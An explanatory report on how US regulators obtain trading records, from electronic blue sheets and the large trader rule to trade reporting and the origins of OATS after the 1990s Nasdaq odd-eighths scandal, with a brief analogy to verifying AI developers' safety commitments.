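# Market surveillance data: from trade reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail, and what it implies for checking AI developers

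## How securities trading is supervised and why records matter

Market surveillance is the monitoring of orders and trades in securities for signs of misconduct. In the United States, a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shares this work with the exchanges and other bodies that must by law police their own members. In January 2026 alone, investors and dealers traded over 388 billion exchange-listed shares, worth more than $20 trillion, according to the SEC's rule proposal *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026).

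A securities market supervisor has to find out what firms did without taking their word for it. A broker that cheats a customer does so inside its own computer systems, where the customer often cannot detect it, and the broker has an incentive to hide this from the supervisor. Records partly solve this problem because firms make them as events occur, before anyone knows which day or customer an investigator will pick. Many trading events also involve two firms, so the supervisor can compare their records.

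Brokers must also look for misconduct among their own customers and staff, and some do it badly. The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, describes firms that set their alert thresholds too high or too low to pick out meaningful activity, ignored patterns that ran over several days, or left alerts unreviewed. A regulator that relied on those firms' alerts would have missed the same activity.

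Over several decades, US regulators have moved from asking brokers for records case by case to collecting them every day. The largest collection is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of order and trade events in US stocks and listed options. In November 2026 the SEC proposed bringing the CAT under its direct control, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). A body checking whether AI developers keep their published safety commitments would start in roughly the same position as securities regulators did, because developers hold most of the evidence.

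### Regulators, firms and trading venues

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes the SEC responsible for overseeing the securities markets. The SEC writes rules, examines firms, investigates suspected misconduct and brings enforcement cases.

The same Act makes every stock or options exchange a self-regulatory organization (SRO). An SRO must follow the Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules, and must make its members follow them. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), an April request for public comment, lists 27 SROs. FINRA is the only one of these that is not an exchange. Its members are broker-dealers. By late November there were 29 SROs, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

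A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers, for itself, or both. Much of the work of supervision arises because firms do both, since a firm that holds a customer's order can trade in the same stock for its own profit. The SEC counted 3,277 registered broker-dealers at the end of 2025, about a quarter fewer than in 2015. Many are introducing brokers, which take customers' orders but leave the customers' cash and securities with another firm, the carrying broker.

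Shares trade on exchanges and in several kinds of off-exchange venue:

- Exchanges publicly display quotes, meaning the prices at which someone stands ready to buy (a bid) or to sell (an offer). In January 2026 there were 17 stock exchanges, against eight in 2005.
- Alternative trading systems (ATSs) match buyers with sellers much as an exchange does, but register as broker-dealers. There were 33 for listed shares in January 2026. None put its quotes into the public data feeds, and traders call such venues dark pools.
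- Wholesalers are dealers that take orders from retail brokers and fill them from their own holdings. They handle most of the orders that individual investors want filled at once.

Off-exchange venues accounted for 49.9% of the shares traded in January 2026, according to the SEC, and 50.6% in 2025 as a whole, according to the *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* from Cboe, a large exchange operator. An exchange that examined only its own records would therefore see a fraction of the trading in any widely held stock.

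### The life of one order

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 10,000 shares at no more than $20 each. Broker A is a small introducing broker with no connection to any exchange, so it passes the order to Broker B. Broker B uses a smart order router, a program that splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and picks a venue for each. The router sends an order for 3,000 shares to a dark pool, one for 5,000 to Exchange X and one for 2,000 to a wholesaler. Some of these orders do not fill, so Broker B cancels them and tries again at Exchange Y.

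| What happens | Who holds a record | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer places the order with Broker A | Broker A: the customer's name and account, the instructions, the time of receipt | Where the order goes after Broker B has it |
| Broker A passes the order to Broker B | Both brokers, each under its own order number | Broker B's record names Broker A as the client and omits the customer |
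| Broker B splits the order | Broker B alone | The customer's name |
| The dark pool fills 2,000 shares and Broker B cancels 1,000 | Broker B and the dark pool's operator | The operator has no sign of the parent order |
| Exchange X fills 3,000 shares and Broker B cancels 2,000 | Broker B and Exchange X | The exchange has no sign of the parent order |
| The wholesaler sells 2,000 shares from its own holdings | Broker B and the wholesaler | The wholesaler has no sign of the parent order |
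| Exchange Y fills the remaining 3,000 shares | Broker B and Exchange Y | The exchange has no sign that these shares failed to trade elsewhere first |

The order lifecycle is the whole sequence from the customer's instruction to the last fill or cancellation. No party in the example holds all of it. Broker A knows who the customer is, Broker B knows how the order was routed, and each venue knows what happened on its own system.

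Hand-offs of this kind are common among smaller firms. The SEC found that 1,060 broker-dealers originated orders bound for an exchange or ATS in January 2026, and that 785 of them left the execution to another broker. But for about 82% of dollar volume, the firm that took the order also sent it to the venue. Large investors often spread their trading over several brokers, so a supervisor interested in one fund's trading may have to piece it together from firms that don't know about each other's part in it.

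The example also shows the difference between trade data and order data. Trade reports record only completed transactions, so they would cover the four fills, 10,000 shares in all. They would not show that Broker B had offered to buy 3,000 shares at one venue before withdrawing the offer and buying them at another, or how long the customer waited. A supervisor needs order data to see this, because it records the receipt, routing, change and cancellation of each order, including orders that never led to a trade.

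### The conduct to check

Insider trading is buying or selling a security based on important non-public information, in breach of a duty to keep that information confidential or not to use it. The main evidence is the executed trades and the names behind them. An investigator lists the accounts that bought shortly before a takeover became public and looks for people with a link to the deal. For this, the day of the trade is often enough, without the exact time. Trading records cannot show what the buyer knew, so the investigator still needs emails, phone records or witnesses.

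In wash trading, the same person is on both sides of a trade, so ownership does not really change. FINRA notes that some traders do it to collect the rebates that exchanges pay for posting orders. Prearranged trading is similar, but separate parties agree on the trades beforehand, for example to make a stock look actively traded. Trade data show that the purchases and sales took place, but exposing the scheme requires knowing who the customers were, often across more than one broker.

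A trader's identity can be hard to establish even with full access to brokers' files. In frauds involving small companies' shares, FINRA has observed suspected nominee accounts, which are in one person's name but controlled by someone else. Some transfer their shares to omnibus accounts abroad, where a financial institution pools many clients' holdings under its own name. A US broker's customer record may then identify only the foreign institution.

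Spoofing is placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades, to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is a form of spoofing that uses several such orders at different prices. For example, a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at $20.05 when the best bid is $20.00. The trader posts orders to buy 5,000 shares at each of $19.99, $19.98 and $19.97. Other traders take this for strong demand and raise their bids. The first trader then sells at $20.05 and cancels the buy orders.

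The trade report from this episode shows an ordinary sale of 1,000 shares. The deception was in the orders for 15,000 shares that never traded, so a supervisor needs those unfilled orders, the times at which the trader entered and cancelled them, and the identity of the trader, who may have sold through one broker and posted the false orders through another. Regulators use electronic blue sheets to ask brokers for trades and customer names, but the SEC notes that these cover only executed trades and that investigations of layering and spoofing draw on order data from the CAT. Even with complete order data, investigators usually have to infer intent from a repeated pattern, because honest traders also cancel orders all the time.

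Trading ahead occurs when a broker holds a customer's order and first trades for its own account, at a price the customer could have had. A related abuse, front running, uses advance knowledge of a large order that is likely to move the price. A firm that bought one second before the customer's order arrived may have done nothing wrong, but a firm that bought one second after it arrived would have to explain the trade. Trade reports give the times of the firm's and the customer's purchases, but not when the customer's order arrived. The supervisor also needs that time, recorded by clocks that agree closely enough to put the events in order.

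Brokers also owe their customers a duty of best execution, which means seeking the most favorable terms reasonably available in the circumstances. They have reasons to fall short, because some venues pay rebates for orders, some wholesalers pay retail brokers for their customers' orders, and some brokers have a corporate tie to a venue. To check a trade, a supervisor compares its price with the quotes on other venues at the same instant and looks at where else the broker could have sent the order. The supervisor also needs to consider the customer's instructions, because large investors often give the broker discretion over timing and price, and a trade that looks late or expensive by itself may have been part of a sensible plan for the whole order.

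A separate SEC rule from 2005, Rule 611, requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent, with some exceptions, filling an order at a worse price than the best quote displayed by another venue. In June 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule, arguing in part that the duty of best execution makes it unnecessary. Without Rule 611, supervision would depend more on that broader duty, which a supervisor cannot test by comparing two prices.

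### What the public can see

Investors can get a good deal of market data without asking a regulator. Firms called securities information processors combine reports from all the exchanges and from FINRA into public feeds, which traders call the consolidated tape. The feeds carry the best current bid and offer for each stock and the price and size of each completed trade.

In the example above, anyone watching the tape could see the four fills. The two from the dark pool and the wholesaler would appear as off-exchange trades, without the name of the venue. FINRA's *ATS Transparency Data Quarterly Statistics* cover individual dark pools, but give only each one's total shares, total trades and average trade size. The tape would not show who was buying, or that the four fills belonged together.

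Quotes are also incomplete because exchanges accept hidden orders. The SEC found that 30.7% of stock volume at the median exchange traded against hidden orders in the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.0% in early 2015.

Exchanges sell more detailed feeds, and the SEC combines some of these with the public ones in a tool called MIDAS. The SEC says that even the combined data cannot be used to trace an order from its origin through routing to execution or cancellation. A venue's feed begins when an order reaches the venue, so it leaves out the customer's instruction and the broker's decisions before that point.

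Regulators can go further because they can obtain brokers' records of customers' names, the time an order arrived, and the route it took. There are good reasons to keep such data from the public. An investor halfway through a large purchase would pay more for the rest if other traders could see the order, and a customer's trading history is private financial information. Some regulatory data are much less detailed, such as the daily totals by firm supplied by clearing houses, which settle trades between firms. The SEC describes these totals as typically a starting point that helps investigators decide whom to contact.

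### The power to demand records

The legal basis is Section 17 of the Exchange Act, titled *Records and reports* in the U.S. Code. It requires exchanges, broker-dealers and several other kinds of firm to make and keep records for set periods, furnish copies and file reports, as the SEC prescribes by rule. These requirements apply even when no one suspects wrongdoing. One such rule, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an itemized daily record of all purchases and sales. SROs have similar rules for their members. The SEC relies on Section 17 and Section 11A, which covers the national market system, for its authority to order the creation of the CAT. Opponents have challenged that authority in court.

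### Four questions about any system of records

Even when a regulator has the power to demand records, their usefulness depends on the answers to four questions, which apply to paper forms as well as to the CAT.

- What does the system record? Trades and names may be enough to open an insider trading case. They are of little use against spoofing if nobody kept the cancelled orders.
- Who reports it? If only one firm reports an event, the regulator may never notice an omission or a false entry. If the firm on the other side reports it too, a mismatch gives the regulator something to ask about.
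- How fast does it arrive? Records that take weeks to collect can still support a prosecution, but they are little help to a regulator trying to stop a scheme in progress or explain a market crash while trading continues.
- Can the regulator join it to other records? Two records join only if they share some field, such as an order number, that identifies the same event in both.

The last of these has caused particular trouble. The SEC reviewed the record systems that preceded the CAT and found that some shared no identifying fields, or had fields too coarse to tell one event from another. Converting the data into a single format introduced more errors, and where automatic matching failed, staff had to match records by hand before they could finish an investigation. In the example, even if Broker A and Broker B each recorded the same 10,000 shares perfectly, a regulator could not connect the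 customer with the trades unless one firm had also recorded the other's order number.

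## Records handed over on request

The simplest way for a regulator to obtain trading records is to leave them with the firms and ask for what it needs. For several decades SEC staff mailed printed forms to broker-dealers, whose staff filled them in by hand and mailed them back. The forms were blue, and the industry still calls the records "blue sheets".

In the late 1980s, as trading volumes grew, the SEC and the SROs designed a common electronic format, the electronic blue sheet (EBS) system, to replace the paper. A firm's software searches its account records and copies the relevant trades into this format, and the firm sends the file. SRO rules already required firms to respond this way when the SEC adopted its own version, Rule 17a-25, in 2001.

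Rule 17a-25 created no new records, because earlier rules already required brokers to keep all the information. Answering requests also took little time. The SEC was sending about 14,000 requests a year, and estimated that a firm with the right software needed eight minutes to answer one. About 350 of the requests went to firms that answered by hand, which took an hour and a half each. On those figures, the industry spent 2,345 hours a year on answers, slightly more than one full-time job. The SEC expected fewer than 100 firms to need new software, at about $150,000 each.

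### One request, step by step

Suppose a company announces on a Monday morning that a competitor will buy it, and its shares jump 40%. An SEC investigator suspects that someone traded on the news in advance.

1. The investigator chooses the stock and a review period, for example the four weeks before the announcement.
2. The investigator chooses the firms to ask. SEC staff usually write to the clearing firms that were most active in the stock. A clearing firm settles trades, both its own and those of smaller brokers, so it has records of many brokers' customers. The clearing house's daily totals help the investigator pick.
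3. Each firm has ten business days to return every trade in the stock during the period, for its own accounts and for its customers'.
4. The investigator combines the answers and looks for accounts with unusual purchases.
5. The investigator asks the brokers of those accounts for more documents, and compares the account holders with the people who knew about the deal.

FINRA can send requests of the same kind to its members under its own rules.

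What a firm returns depends on whose trade it was:

- For a trade on its own account (a proprietary trade), the firm gives its clearing number and that of the firm on the other side, the security, the date, the quantity, the price, the account number and the market where the trade took place. It also states whether the trade was a purchase, a sale or a short sale, meaning a sale of shares that the seller does not own.
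- For a customer's trade, the firm gives all of this and adds the customer's name, address and tax number, the date the account opened, the branch and the representative responsible, and whether the broker had solicited the order. If the customer belongs to another broker, the firm also states whether that broker acted as an agent or traded for itself.

The investigator uses these fields for much of the narrowing in step 4. A thousand accounts may have bought the stock in those four weeks, most for ordinary reasons. An account that opened ten days before the announcement, bought 20,000 shares on an unsolicited order and made no other trade in the stock deserves a closer look. A person's tax number is the same at every broker, so if someone bought 7,000 shares through each of three brokers, the investigator can add the purchases together, even though no single one looked remarkable.

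The SEC originally wanted the name of the customer's employer as well, which would have helped staff quickly find a buyer who worked for one of the two companies or their banks. Brokers replied that many of them could not readily retrieve it from the systems that produce blue sheets. The SEC dropped the field from the final rule, reasoning that staff could get the employer's name later from the broker or the customer.

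That later stage relies on manual requests, which can be as simple as an email to the broker. The investigator might ask for the account-opening documents or messages between the customer and the representative. The answers have no standard format, so staff have to read and organize them case by case.

If the first response to a request names only another financial institution, the investigator has to write to that institution and wait again. In a comment letter on the future of the CAT, FINRA (2026) quotes the SEC's 2012 assessment that identifying customers was "very labor intensive, time-consuming, and error prone".

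### When two firms report the same trade

Large investors' trades can be counted twice because these investors often trade through several brokers but keep their positions at one, called the prime broker. Suppose a hedge fund buys 50,000 shares through Broker C, which forwards them to the fund's account at Broker D. If the SEC asks both firms for their trades, each reports 50,000 shares, and the fund appears to have bought 100,000.

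A similar problem arises when a broker buys shares for customers in small amounts during the day, collects them in one account, and moves them to the customers' accounts at a single average price after the close. The purchases then appear in both the collecting account and the customers' accounts. The SEC acknowledged in 2001 that its analyses may have counted some trades twice for these reasons.

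Rule 17a-25 therefore requires firms to mark such transfers. The first draft would also have made a prime broker identify each firm that had sent it trades, so that staff could match the two firms' answers directly. The industry and the SROs objected that this would be costly and hard to fit into the format, and the SEC accepted a simple code for the type of transaction instead. Staff can tell from the code that a trade moved between firms, but may still have to work out which entries belong together.

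The SEC also considered asking for the time of each trade. Brokers produced blue sheets from their account records, and many had no automatic link between those records and the files that held order times. Clearing firms often did not have the times for the smaller brokers they served. The SEC left the field out, though it noted that times would help in studying sharp market moves. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-38* later listed execution time, to the second, among the required fields.

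### The large trader rule

Blue sheets worked well when the SEC had questions about one or two stocks over a short period, but much less well when it tried to reconstruct what had happened across the market, as it did in 1994 and 1997. Staff then had to combine answers on many stocks from many firms, and found it hard to add up the trades of any one participant.

Rule 13h-1, which the SEC adopted in 2011, makes this easier by giving the largest traders a number. It applies to anyone who has discretion over trading in one or more accounts and whose transactions in exchange-listed stocks and options reach either of these levels:

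- in one day, 2 million shares or $20 million;
- in one calendar month, 20 million shares or $200 million.

Reaching any one of the four figures is enough to qualify. A fund that trades 1.2 million shares at $10 each in a day, for a total of $12 million, stays below both daily limits. If it does so on 20 days in a month, it qualifies because it has traded 24 million shares worth $240 million.

A large trader must file a form with the SEC describing itself and its affiliates. The SEC then issues an identification number, which the trader gives to every broker it uses. When the SEC sends a blue sheet request, the brokers include the number in their answers. A fund that trades through six brokers under several account names then appears under one number in all six files. The large trader rule does not require brokers to report these trades every day, so the SEC still has to request them.

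The thresholds have become low relative to the market. FINRA puts the average daily value of trading in US listed shares at $828.1 billion in 2025, so a trader can qualify with about one forty-thousandth of a day's trading. In its April 2026 request for comment, the SEC asked whether it should raise all four thresholds fivefold, to 10 million shares or $100 million in a day and 100 million shares or $1 billion in a month. This would spare smaller funds the paperwork, but it would also shorten the list of known traders.

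A more basic weakness is that traders have to come forward themselves. Brokers must keep similar records on any customer they know, or have reason to know, is a large trader without a number. But a broker only has to consider the trades it handles. A trader who buys $10 million of shares through each of three brokers has bought $30 million in total, and none of the three would notice. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that this monitoring is ineffective for that reason. It proposed that the SEC look for such traders in the CAT, which covers all brokers.

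### What a request cannot reach

Blue sheets contain only executed trades. In the spoofing example from the previous section, they would show the trader's name and the sale of 1,000 shares, but not the false buy orders. Investigators could manually request the broker's order records, but they would need a reason to do so. If the trader had used two brokers, investigators would also have to combine the two sets of records themselves.

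In every case, an investigator needs a reason to request records and has to pick the stock and the dates first. A takeover provides both, because the price jump is public and the investigator knows roughly when the leak could have happened. A broker that trades ahead of its customers for a few cents a share, in hundreds of stocks, causes no such jump. Unless a customer or an employee complains, or an examiner finds the trading in the broker's books, the regulator may have no reason to request the records.

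The design limits how much the government holds about people's trading, but less than one might think. A request returns the names, addresses and tax numbers of everyone who traded the stock through the chosen firms in the period, and nearly all of them will have done nothing wrong.

Blue sheets cover bonds, which the CAT does not, and can cover trades older than the five years for which the CAT must keep data. They also include customers' names, and regulators have relied on them more for this since the CAT stopped collecting such details.

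### When the answers are wrong

A regulator that depends on firms' answers also depends on the software that produces them. For 15 years, Citigroup's software left trades out of the bank's answers to the SEC. The bank filtered out test trades, which carried branch codes from 089 to 100, according to IBTimes UK's *Citigroup fined $7m over software bug that misreported trading data*. In 1998 it began giving real branches codes that mixed digits and letters, such as 10B and 10C. The program treated these codes as part of the test range and deleted those branches' trades from the answers, The Register (2016) reported.

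The error lasted from May 1999 to April 2014 and removed 26,810 trades from more than 2,300 answers, according to the SEC's *Citigroup Provided Incomplete Blue Sheet Data for 15 Years* (2016). That is about 12 per answer, which would be hard to notice in a file with thousands of entries. Citigroup took nine months to tell the SEC after finding the error. It paid a $7 million penalty, the largest for faulty blue sheets at the time.

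SG Americas, the US brokerage arm of the French bank Société Générale, sent the SEC 16,442 answers to requests for trade data between January 2014 and July 2019, and 13,656 of them (83%) contained deficient data, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Broker-Dealer to Pay $3.1M for Bad Trade Data* (2020). The SEC (2020) blamed coding errors that the firm had not detected, and found that the firm's procedures for checking its answers were inadequate. The firm paid $1.55 million each to the SEC and FINRA.

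The SEC settled another case in June 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026). From March 2018 to December 2023, a broker-dealer had sent faulty answers to requests for trading data, affecting at least 51.8 million transactions. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With SEC Over Faulty Trading-Data Reports* attributes the faulty answers to coding errors at the broker-dealer or its vendors. The broker-dealer paid $1.9 million.

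The errors counted in these totals differ in seriousness. In the 2026 case, over 48.1 million transactions had a missing or incorrect transaction-type code, but an investigator could still have found the buyer. The firm's failure to report roughly 2.5 million trades was more serious, because the investigator would not have known they existed. Convergex, another broker, sent answers without customers' names, addresses or tax numbers, according to Mondaq's *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges of Inaccurate and Incomplete Securities Trading Information*. Regulators need blue sheets mainly for those fields. FINRA had already penalized Convergex in 2012 for the same failures.

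Errors can also start outside the broker. OZ Management, an investment manager, paid $4.25 million in 2015 after it gave inaccurate trade data to four of its prime brokers. The data made the brokers' blue sheets wrong for nearly six years.

These errors lasted so long partly because the regulator had little to compare the answers with. SEC staff might find a missing entry if they also asked the firm on the other side of the trade, but they usually ask only the most active firms. They could compare an answer with the clearing house's totals, and would probably notice if half of a firm's volume was missing, but they would be unlikely to notice a dozen missing trades.

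Regulators have mostly responded by telling firms to check their own work. FINRA's *Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG) Requires Validation of Electronic Blue Sheet Submissions* explains that in 2005 a group of SROs required firms to validate their blue sheets after finding more errors, some of them long-standing. Later penalties suggest that this requirement did not achieve much by itself. In 2023 Goldman Sachs paid $6 million for 43 types of error that affected at least 163 million transactions over about ten years. The SEC (2023) again found that the firm had lacked adequate checks. Goldman found and reported 29 of the 43 types only when it reviewed its whole reporting program.

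### The European Union and Britain

The European Union relies less on requests. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), which took effect in 2018, investment firms must report their transactions to a national authority by the end of the next working day. Each report has 65 fields, including the price, quantity and time, codes that identify the buyer and the seller, and the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. An authority that suspects insider trading can therefore search for the buyers in data it already has, or obtain the data from another national authority.

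EU rules require trading venues to keep records of all orders in their systems for at least five years, in a prescribed format, and to supply them when an authority asks. Investment firms must also keep their own order records for five years. The common format makes it easier to combine records from several venues, but an authority that wants to study spoofing across venues still has to request the data.

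European authorities receive customers' identities every day and ask for the orders. The US arrangement is now close to the reverse, since regulators receive orders every day through the CAT and ask brokers for customers' names.

Daily reporting has not prevented long-running errors. In March 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Goldman Sachs' London arm £34.3 million for failures affecting 220.2 million transaction reports between 2007 and 2017, under the rules that preceded MiFIR. That month it also fined the Swiss bank UBS £27.6 million for failures affecting 135.8 million reports. Both banks' errors lasted more than nine years, about as long as Goldman's blue sheet errors in the United States. An authority can test daily reports as they arrive, but a correctly formatted report with wrong content will pass many of these tests.

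Both jurisdictions have since looked for ways to reduce the reporting burden. In June 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority asked for views on removing overlaps between MiFIR and the reporting rules for derivatives and securities lending. One option was a single report covering all of them. In November 2025 the FCA proposed cutting the British report from 65 fields to 52 and dropping foreign exchange derivatives from it. It also proposed that firms correct past errors going back three years instead of five, which would leave older faulty reports uncorrected.

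## Standing reports of trades and orders, one market at a time

US broker-dealers also send some records without a request. The first were reports of completed trades, most of which are also public. Reports of orders came later, after the SEC found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had discouraged price competition and hidden trades from their customers. Regulators built each system for a particular market, usually after something had gone wrong there, and the records were hard to combine.

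### Off-exchange stock trades

Exchanges report the share trades made on them, and a FINRA member has to report any trade made elsewhere, usually through a trade reporting facility (TRF). According to FINRA (2026), there are three TRFs. FINRA is responsible for all of them, but Nasdaq runs two and a company in the New York Stock Exchange group runs the third. Members can choose which to use.

FINRA's *6380B. Transaction Reporting* requires the member to report a trade as soon as practicable, and no later than 10 seconds after it. The limit was 90 seconds in the mid-1990s and 30 seconds until the SEC's *Order Approving the Proposed Rule Change* (2013). A firm breaks the rule if it programs its systems to hold every report until the last permitted second.

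Only one firm reports each trade to the public:

- If a member trades with a customer or another non-member, the member reports.
- If two members trade, the "executing party" reports. This is the firm that received the order, did not send it on to anyone else, and carried it out.
- If two members negotiate a trade by telephone and both fit that description, the seller's side reports, unless the two agree otherwise and the seller's side documents the agreement at the time.

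In the earlier example of an order for 10,000 shares, the dark pool's operator and the wholesaler would each report a trade, and Broker B would report neither trade.

The report gives the stock, the number of shares, the price, the time, and whether the trade was a purchase, a sale or a short sale. If the firm has to keep records of the order behind the trade for the CAT, the report also includes an identifier that a regulator can use to find that order.

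The reported price excludes the broker's charges. If a dealer sells a customer 100 shares at $40.10, including a 10-cent mark-up over the market price, it reports a trade at $40. Customers can therefore use the tape to judge the market price, but not to see what other customers paid their dealers on top of it.

Some reports go only to regulators and to the systems that settle trades. Suppose Member A matches an order from Member B with one from Member C. Member A sends one report for publication that identifies Member B, and a second, unpublished report that identifies Member C. The tape shows a single trade, and FINRA can identify all three firms. A broker that buys shares in its own name just to fill a customer's order at the same price also reports a single trade to the public, which avoids the kind of double counting that affects blue sheets.

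Members have had to wait until FINRA's reporting facilities open in the morning to report overnight trades. The facilities opened at 8 a.m. until March 2026, when FINRA moved the opening to 4 a.m. Members now report most trades from the preceding night by 4:15 a.m. In July FINRA filed a rule change to run the facilities from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, with a one-hour pause each evening from Monday to Thursday. The 10-second reporting limit would then apply through the night. FINRA tied the start of the new hours to a matching extension of the public data feeds' hours, which the committees in charge of the feeds planned for December 6, 2026.

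### Bonds

Most bonds trade away from exchanges, between dealers and their customers. Since 2002 FINRA has collected and published reports of these trades through its Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE). Dealers have up to 15 minutes to report trades in many of the bonds it covers.

The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2024) would have required dealers to report fully electronic trades within one minute instead of 15. Trades with a manual step would have kept the 15-minute limit for a year, followed by a 10-minute limit for two years and a five-minute limit after that. FINRA never put the change into effect and asked to withdraw it. The SEC agreed in its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 6730* (2025).

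Dealers had objected that they could not report some trades within the shorter limits. Someone has to type in the details of trades agreed by telephone or chat. An investment adviser may also buy a large block of bonds and divide it among tens of thousands of customer accounts, with a separate report for each. FINRA has since allowed firms that are both brokers and advisers to report such a division once.

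Dimensional Fund Advisors, an investment manager, opposed the withdrawal, arguing that faster publication would reduce the advantage of those who already know the latest prices. The Healthy Markets Association complained that FINRA had produced no new data to justify its reversal. The SEC disagreed and accepted the dealers' practical difficulties as sufficient grounds for the withdrawal.

FINRA had found that dealers already reported 82.9% of the affected trades within a minute. Supporters of the 15-minute limit took this to mean that a shorter one would add little. But the figure counts large and small trades equally. If the slower 17% include many large trades, other investors are waiting for some of the most useful prices. The delay matters less to an investigator, who can easily wait 15 minutes for a record, than to an investor who needs the price while negotiating a purchase.

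FINRA also changed how TRACE treats corrections. If a dealer reported on time but later corrected a published detail, the system used to mark the report late, which gave dealers a reason not to correct small mistakes. Lateness now depends on when the dealer filed the original report.

### What publication does to dealers

Publishing trade reports lets customers check their dealers without a regulator's help. In the 1990s some Nasdaq dealers hid trades from the public tape to avoid such checks.

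Nasdaq was then a dealer market. Its market makers displayed the prices at which they would buy and sell each stock, and took one or both sides of almost every trade. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007, owned Nasdaq and policed it. In a report on the NASD and Nasdaq, the SEC (1996) reconstructed four trades from June 22, 1994, that moved 20,000 shares of PXRE Corp. from one customer to another through three market makers.

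| Trade | Price (rounded) | Time of trade | Time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker 1 buys from its customer | $24.50 | 12:15 | 12:25:01 |
| Market maker 1 sells to market maker 2 | $24.56 | 12:18 | 12:28:00 |
| Market maker 2 sells to market maker 3 | $24.59 | 12:23 | 1:26:12 |
| Market maker 3 sells to its customer | $24.69 | 12:24 | 12:24:51 |

The buyer paid $3,750 more than the seller had received nine minutes earlier. Market maker 3 did not want its customer to see this, so it asked the other two to hold their reports. Market maker 1 agreed to wait only ten minutes. Its purchase at $24.50 appeared on the tape ten seconds after the customer's own trade, and market maker 3 complained on a recorded telephone call that the customer would see it. Only the final trade was reported within the 90-second limit. None of the other reports carried the marker required for late trades.

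The customer could have objected to the price that same afternoon, or taken its next order to another dealer. A regulator with private access to the records could have imposed a penalty, but would first have had to find these trades among the day's activity. But customers saw only prices and times, so they could not have known that some dealers also told each other the size of customers' orders, and sometimes the customers' names.

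Late reporting was common. SEC staff calculated that Nasdaq dealers reported at least 3.6% of trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. In a sample of trades between dealers where the records also included the other firm's time, the staff found that dealers had reported a further 6.7% late without marking them as late. Large trades were late more often than small ones, which suggested that some delays were deliberate, and traders admitted this in testimony.

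### The missing odd eighths

Stock prices moved in fractions of a dollar at the time, usually in eighths (12.5 cents) for most Nasdaq stocks above $10. Dealers who compete on price should quote odd eighths ($20 1/8, $20 3/8) as well as even ones ($20 1/4, $20 1/2). *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by William Christie and Paul Schultz, showed that dealers in many stocks avoided odd eighths. Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers were implicitly colluding to keep a wide gap, or spread, between the best buying and selling prices.

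The SEC opened an inquiry that autumn and found an unwritten rule that market makers whose buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart should quote only in quarters. This kept the best buying and selling prices in such a stock at least 25 cents apart. Christie and Schultz had noticed the missing eighths but could not have identified the rule because they lacked data on each dealer's spread.

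Before May 1994, over 90% of the roughly 1,900 domestic stocks priced above $10 fit the pattern, and market makers quoted about 78% of them only in quarters. In about two-thirds of the 100 most active domestic stocks, dealers' own spreads were 75 cents or more, and odd eighths appeared less than 1.6% of the time. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250 if the spread was 25 cents and $125 if it was one eighth (12.5 cents).

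To test the more innocent explanation, that traders naturally prefer rounder numbers, the SEC looked at Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what market makers charged the public. The same market makers, quoting the same stocks, used odd and even eighths there almost equally. Quotes on Nasdaq also began to change after the study attracted publicity and investors sued. The share of stocks above $10 with dealer spreads under 75 cents rose from about 12% before May 1994 to about 22% by July 1995.

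The Justice Department found no evidence that all the market makers had expressly agreed on the practice. Market makers enforced it informally, by phoning dealers who narrowed a spread and sometimes refusing to trade with them. One trader said the calls worked because "as a junior trader, I wanted to be accepted".

NASD already knew a good deal about this. One of its committees discussed the practice in June 1990. Its top management also received a memo, written by a senior executive in June 1992, about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who didn't follow the practice. NASD did not investigate either time. When Christie and Schultz's findings became public, it denied them and sponsored research to discredit them. Market-making firms held most of the seats on the committees that ran Nasdaq and decided disciplinary cases. Better records alone would not have changed that, so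 the SEC also required changes to NASD's governance.

### The order to build an audit trail

SEC staff had to subpoena much of their evidence, including thousands of hours of recorded calls from traders' telephone lines. They also obtained more than a year of computer records from NASD, but still had great difficulty working out what had happened to individual orders. In an appendix to the report, the SEC describes order tickets (the slips on which a broker notes a customer's instruction) that firms could not produce or found hard to retrieve, and telephone orders with little documentation. Time stamps were often unreliable, and one firm's left out the seconds.

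The seconds mattered because the firm quote rule requires a market maker to trade at the price it displays, unless it changed its quote before the order arrived. If the quote changed at 10:15:20 and the order ticket shows only 10:15, nobody can tell from these records whether the market maker broke the rule.

In August 1996 NASD settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the main findings. The SEC (1996) ordered it to design and introduce an audit trail within 24 months, and set minimum requirements:

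- The record had to start when a broker-dealer first received an order from a customer or another firm.
- It had to follow the order in time sequence until it was executed, partly executed or left unexecuted.
- Clocks across the Nasdaq market had to agree.

NASD also had to fill at least half the seats on its board and main committees with people from outside the industry or representatives of the public. It agreed to spend $100 million on surveillance and enforcement, including the audit trail, over about five years, and in return the SEC sought no fine.

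### How OATS worked

NASD proposed its Order Audit Trail System (OATS) in August 1997, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1997). Most of the firms and groups that commented supported its aims, but many objected to the timetable, and NASD pushed it back. The first reports were due on March 1, 1999, almost seven months after the original 24-month deadline, which the settlement allowed the SEC to change.

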